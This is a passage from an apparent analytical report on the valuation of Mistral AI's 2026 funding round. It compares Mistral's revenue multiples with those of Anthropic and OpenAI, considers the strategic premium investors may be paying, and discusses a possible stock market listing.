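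The headline valuation rose by about 80 per cent in a year, but part of that rise was the new cash. FW.MEDIA calculated that if all €3 billion bought new shares, the existing business was worth a little over €18 billion, and shares from the previous round had gained about 54 per cent. ASML's original €1.3 billion stake would then be worth around €2 billion on paper. Mistral hasn't said whether existing shareholders sold any shares in the round. If they did, the company received less than €3 billion.

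In dollars the valuation was about $24 billion, or 24 times the $1 billion of ARR that Mistral hoped to reach by December. This multiple isn't comparable with February's 39, which used ARR that Mistral had already reported rather than a target almost four months away. On the earlier estimate of about $725 million of ARR in September, the multiple was 33, so investors were paying nearly as much for each dollar of existing revenue as in February.

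The American companies had become far larger. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and ended the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue for July to September was $17 billion. That is $68 billion a year, so Anthropic was valued at about 26 times its annualised revenue. By 4 December the shares had risen to about 45 per cent above the offer price, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion, or 32 times annualised revenue.

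OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. Landauro and Howcroft reported in September that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion.

| Company | Valuation | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, September 2026, on estimated ARR | $24 billion | $725 million | 33 |
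| Mistral, on its December target | $24 billion | $1 billion | 24 |
| Anthropic, first day of trading | $1.75 trillion | $68 billion | 26 |
| Anthropic, 4 December | About $2.2 trillion | $68 billion | 32 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $50 billion | 17 |

Even if Mistral meets its target, Anthropic's revenue will be at least 68 times as large and OpenAI's about 50 times. Anthropic's valuation multiples are probably a little too high, since its sales have grown since September. Anthropic also counts sales through partners in full. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that a $70 billion figure for OpenAI used the same method. With that figure, OpenAI's valuation multiple would be only about 12.

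Mistral looks more expensive here than it did in February. Its ARR had roughly doubled in the year to September 2026, if the estimate of $725 million is right. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold in a year, yet on its first day of trading investors paid less per dollar of revenue than they had for Mistral. Small companies can often grow fast for longer, which may explain some of the difference. But Mistral's growth alone explains its price less well than it did in 2025.

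### Were investors paying for more than sales?

Some investors probably valued Mistral as an alternative to American AI, even before many customers needed one. A European manufacturer that depends on AI might pay to keep a European supplier in business, much as it pays for insurance, even if the supplier's models aren't the best in the world.

Several analysts saw ASML's investment this way. In Gulf Times' *Mistral emerges as last best hope for Europe AI contender*, Janardan Menon of the investment bank Jefferies wrote that ASML's motives were mainly geopolitical, since it didn't need a stake in an AI company to use AI in its machines. Sander Tordoir of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, called the deal "a bet on the future of a sovereign tech ecosystem". Geopolitics already affects ASML's business, because American pressure has limited which machines it can sell to China.

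ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, denied to the Financial Times that ASML had picked Mistral for being European, and said any gain for European sovereignty was an "additional benefit". Van Gerven (2025), in *The Mistral deal*, doubted that business and geopolitics could be separated so neatly. Fouquet's explanation is believable as a reason for choosing Mistral as a supplier but less convincing as a reason for buying 11 per cent of the company, and on that point Menon has the better argument.

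Samsung's investment made the strategic case for the valuation less about Europe. Paul Murphy, who led the investment firm Lightspeed's early investment in Mistral, said that Samsung was betting on a company of global importance. He told Butcher (2026), in *Mistral’s first investor says it is “uniquely positioned” as a Western counterpart*, that Mistral could be the Western answer to China's open-weight models. He argued that many business uses don't require the most advanced model, and that Mistral could have raised another €10 billion to chase the leaders if that had been its strategy. Murphy was the first investor to join Mistral's board, so he is not a neutral judge, but a Korean electronics company like Samsung has little reason to pay extra for European independence.

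Scarcity may also raise the price, because an investor who wants a large European developer of language models has very few to choose from. Mistral calls itself the only company in the world building everything from open-weight models to computing capacity. Techzine's *Mistral raises 3 billion, Samsung leads round* notes that Google does this too, but agrees that Mistral has no European equivalent.

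One argument against a large strategic premium is that Advent and BlackRock's funds, which also invested, have no factories to protect from an American cut-off and need a financial return. Mistral's strategic position can provide that return only if it leads to sales, cheaper borrowing or a higher share price later. Europe might benefit a great deal from having Mistral, but shareholders gain only from the benefits that someone is willing to pay for.

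The valuation also seems to have changed little over the summer, although events should have raised Mistral's strategic value. Techzine noted that a €3 billion round at a valuation of about €20 billion was already rumoured in June. If the rumours began before the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models that month, neither the cut-off nor the Microsoft agreement in July added more than about €1 billion. Investors may already have priced in such a risk, or the rumours may have come after the cut-off.

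A strategic position can also lose value for political reasons. In November, when the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen was ahead in the polls for France's presidential election, an interviewer described Mistral to Mensch as something of a personal project of President Macron's. eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) reports that Mensch rejected the description and expected support in Europe whoever won. He may well be right, since more than one party wants independent technology, but investors who pay a higher price because of political support have no contract that guarantees it.

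None of this makes the €11.7 billion valuation look unreasonable. In February 2026, the difference between Mistral's multiple and Anthropic's accounted for about $3 billion of it, a little over a fifth, and faster growth could explain some of that. The strategic premium may have been larger than this difference, because a company with weaker models might deserve a lower multiple than its rivals on commercial grounds alone. The stronger reason for doubt is that all these companies were expensive. If investors have overestimated AI's future profits, they overpaid for Mistral too.

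### Will Mistral list its shares?

Mensch has changed his tone on a stock market listing several times. In January 2025 he said "Of course that's the plan," and insisted that Mistral was "not for sale", according to Bloomberg's *French AI Champion Mistral Isn’t for Sale, CEO Mensch Says* (2025). Two months later he denied preparing a listing, and at Davos in 2026 he called it very far away. In September 2026 Bergqvist told Landauro and Howcroft that the timing was "still up in the air" and that no discussions were under way.

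By 17 November Mensch sounded readier to list Mistral. "We won't be doing this this year, but we're definitely getting ready for it," he told a conference in California, adding that Europe was the "natural place" to list. Two days later Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its own listing, more than three times Mistral's valuation. A listing is attractive to Mistral because it needs a lot of money for data centres.

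To list in the EU, Mistral would have to publish a prospectus with audited accounts showing its recognised revenue and losses. International accounting rules would also require it to disclose how much revenue it had under contract but hadn't yet earned, with some exceptions for short contracts. It would have to report any customer that brought in 10 per cent or more of its revenue, though it could withhold the name. Auditors don't normally check ARR, which isn't an accounting measure, but European regulators expect listed companies that publish such figures to define them.
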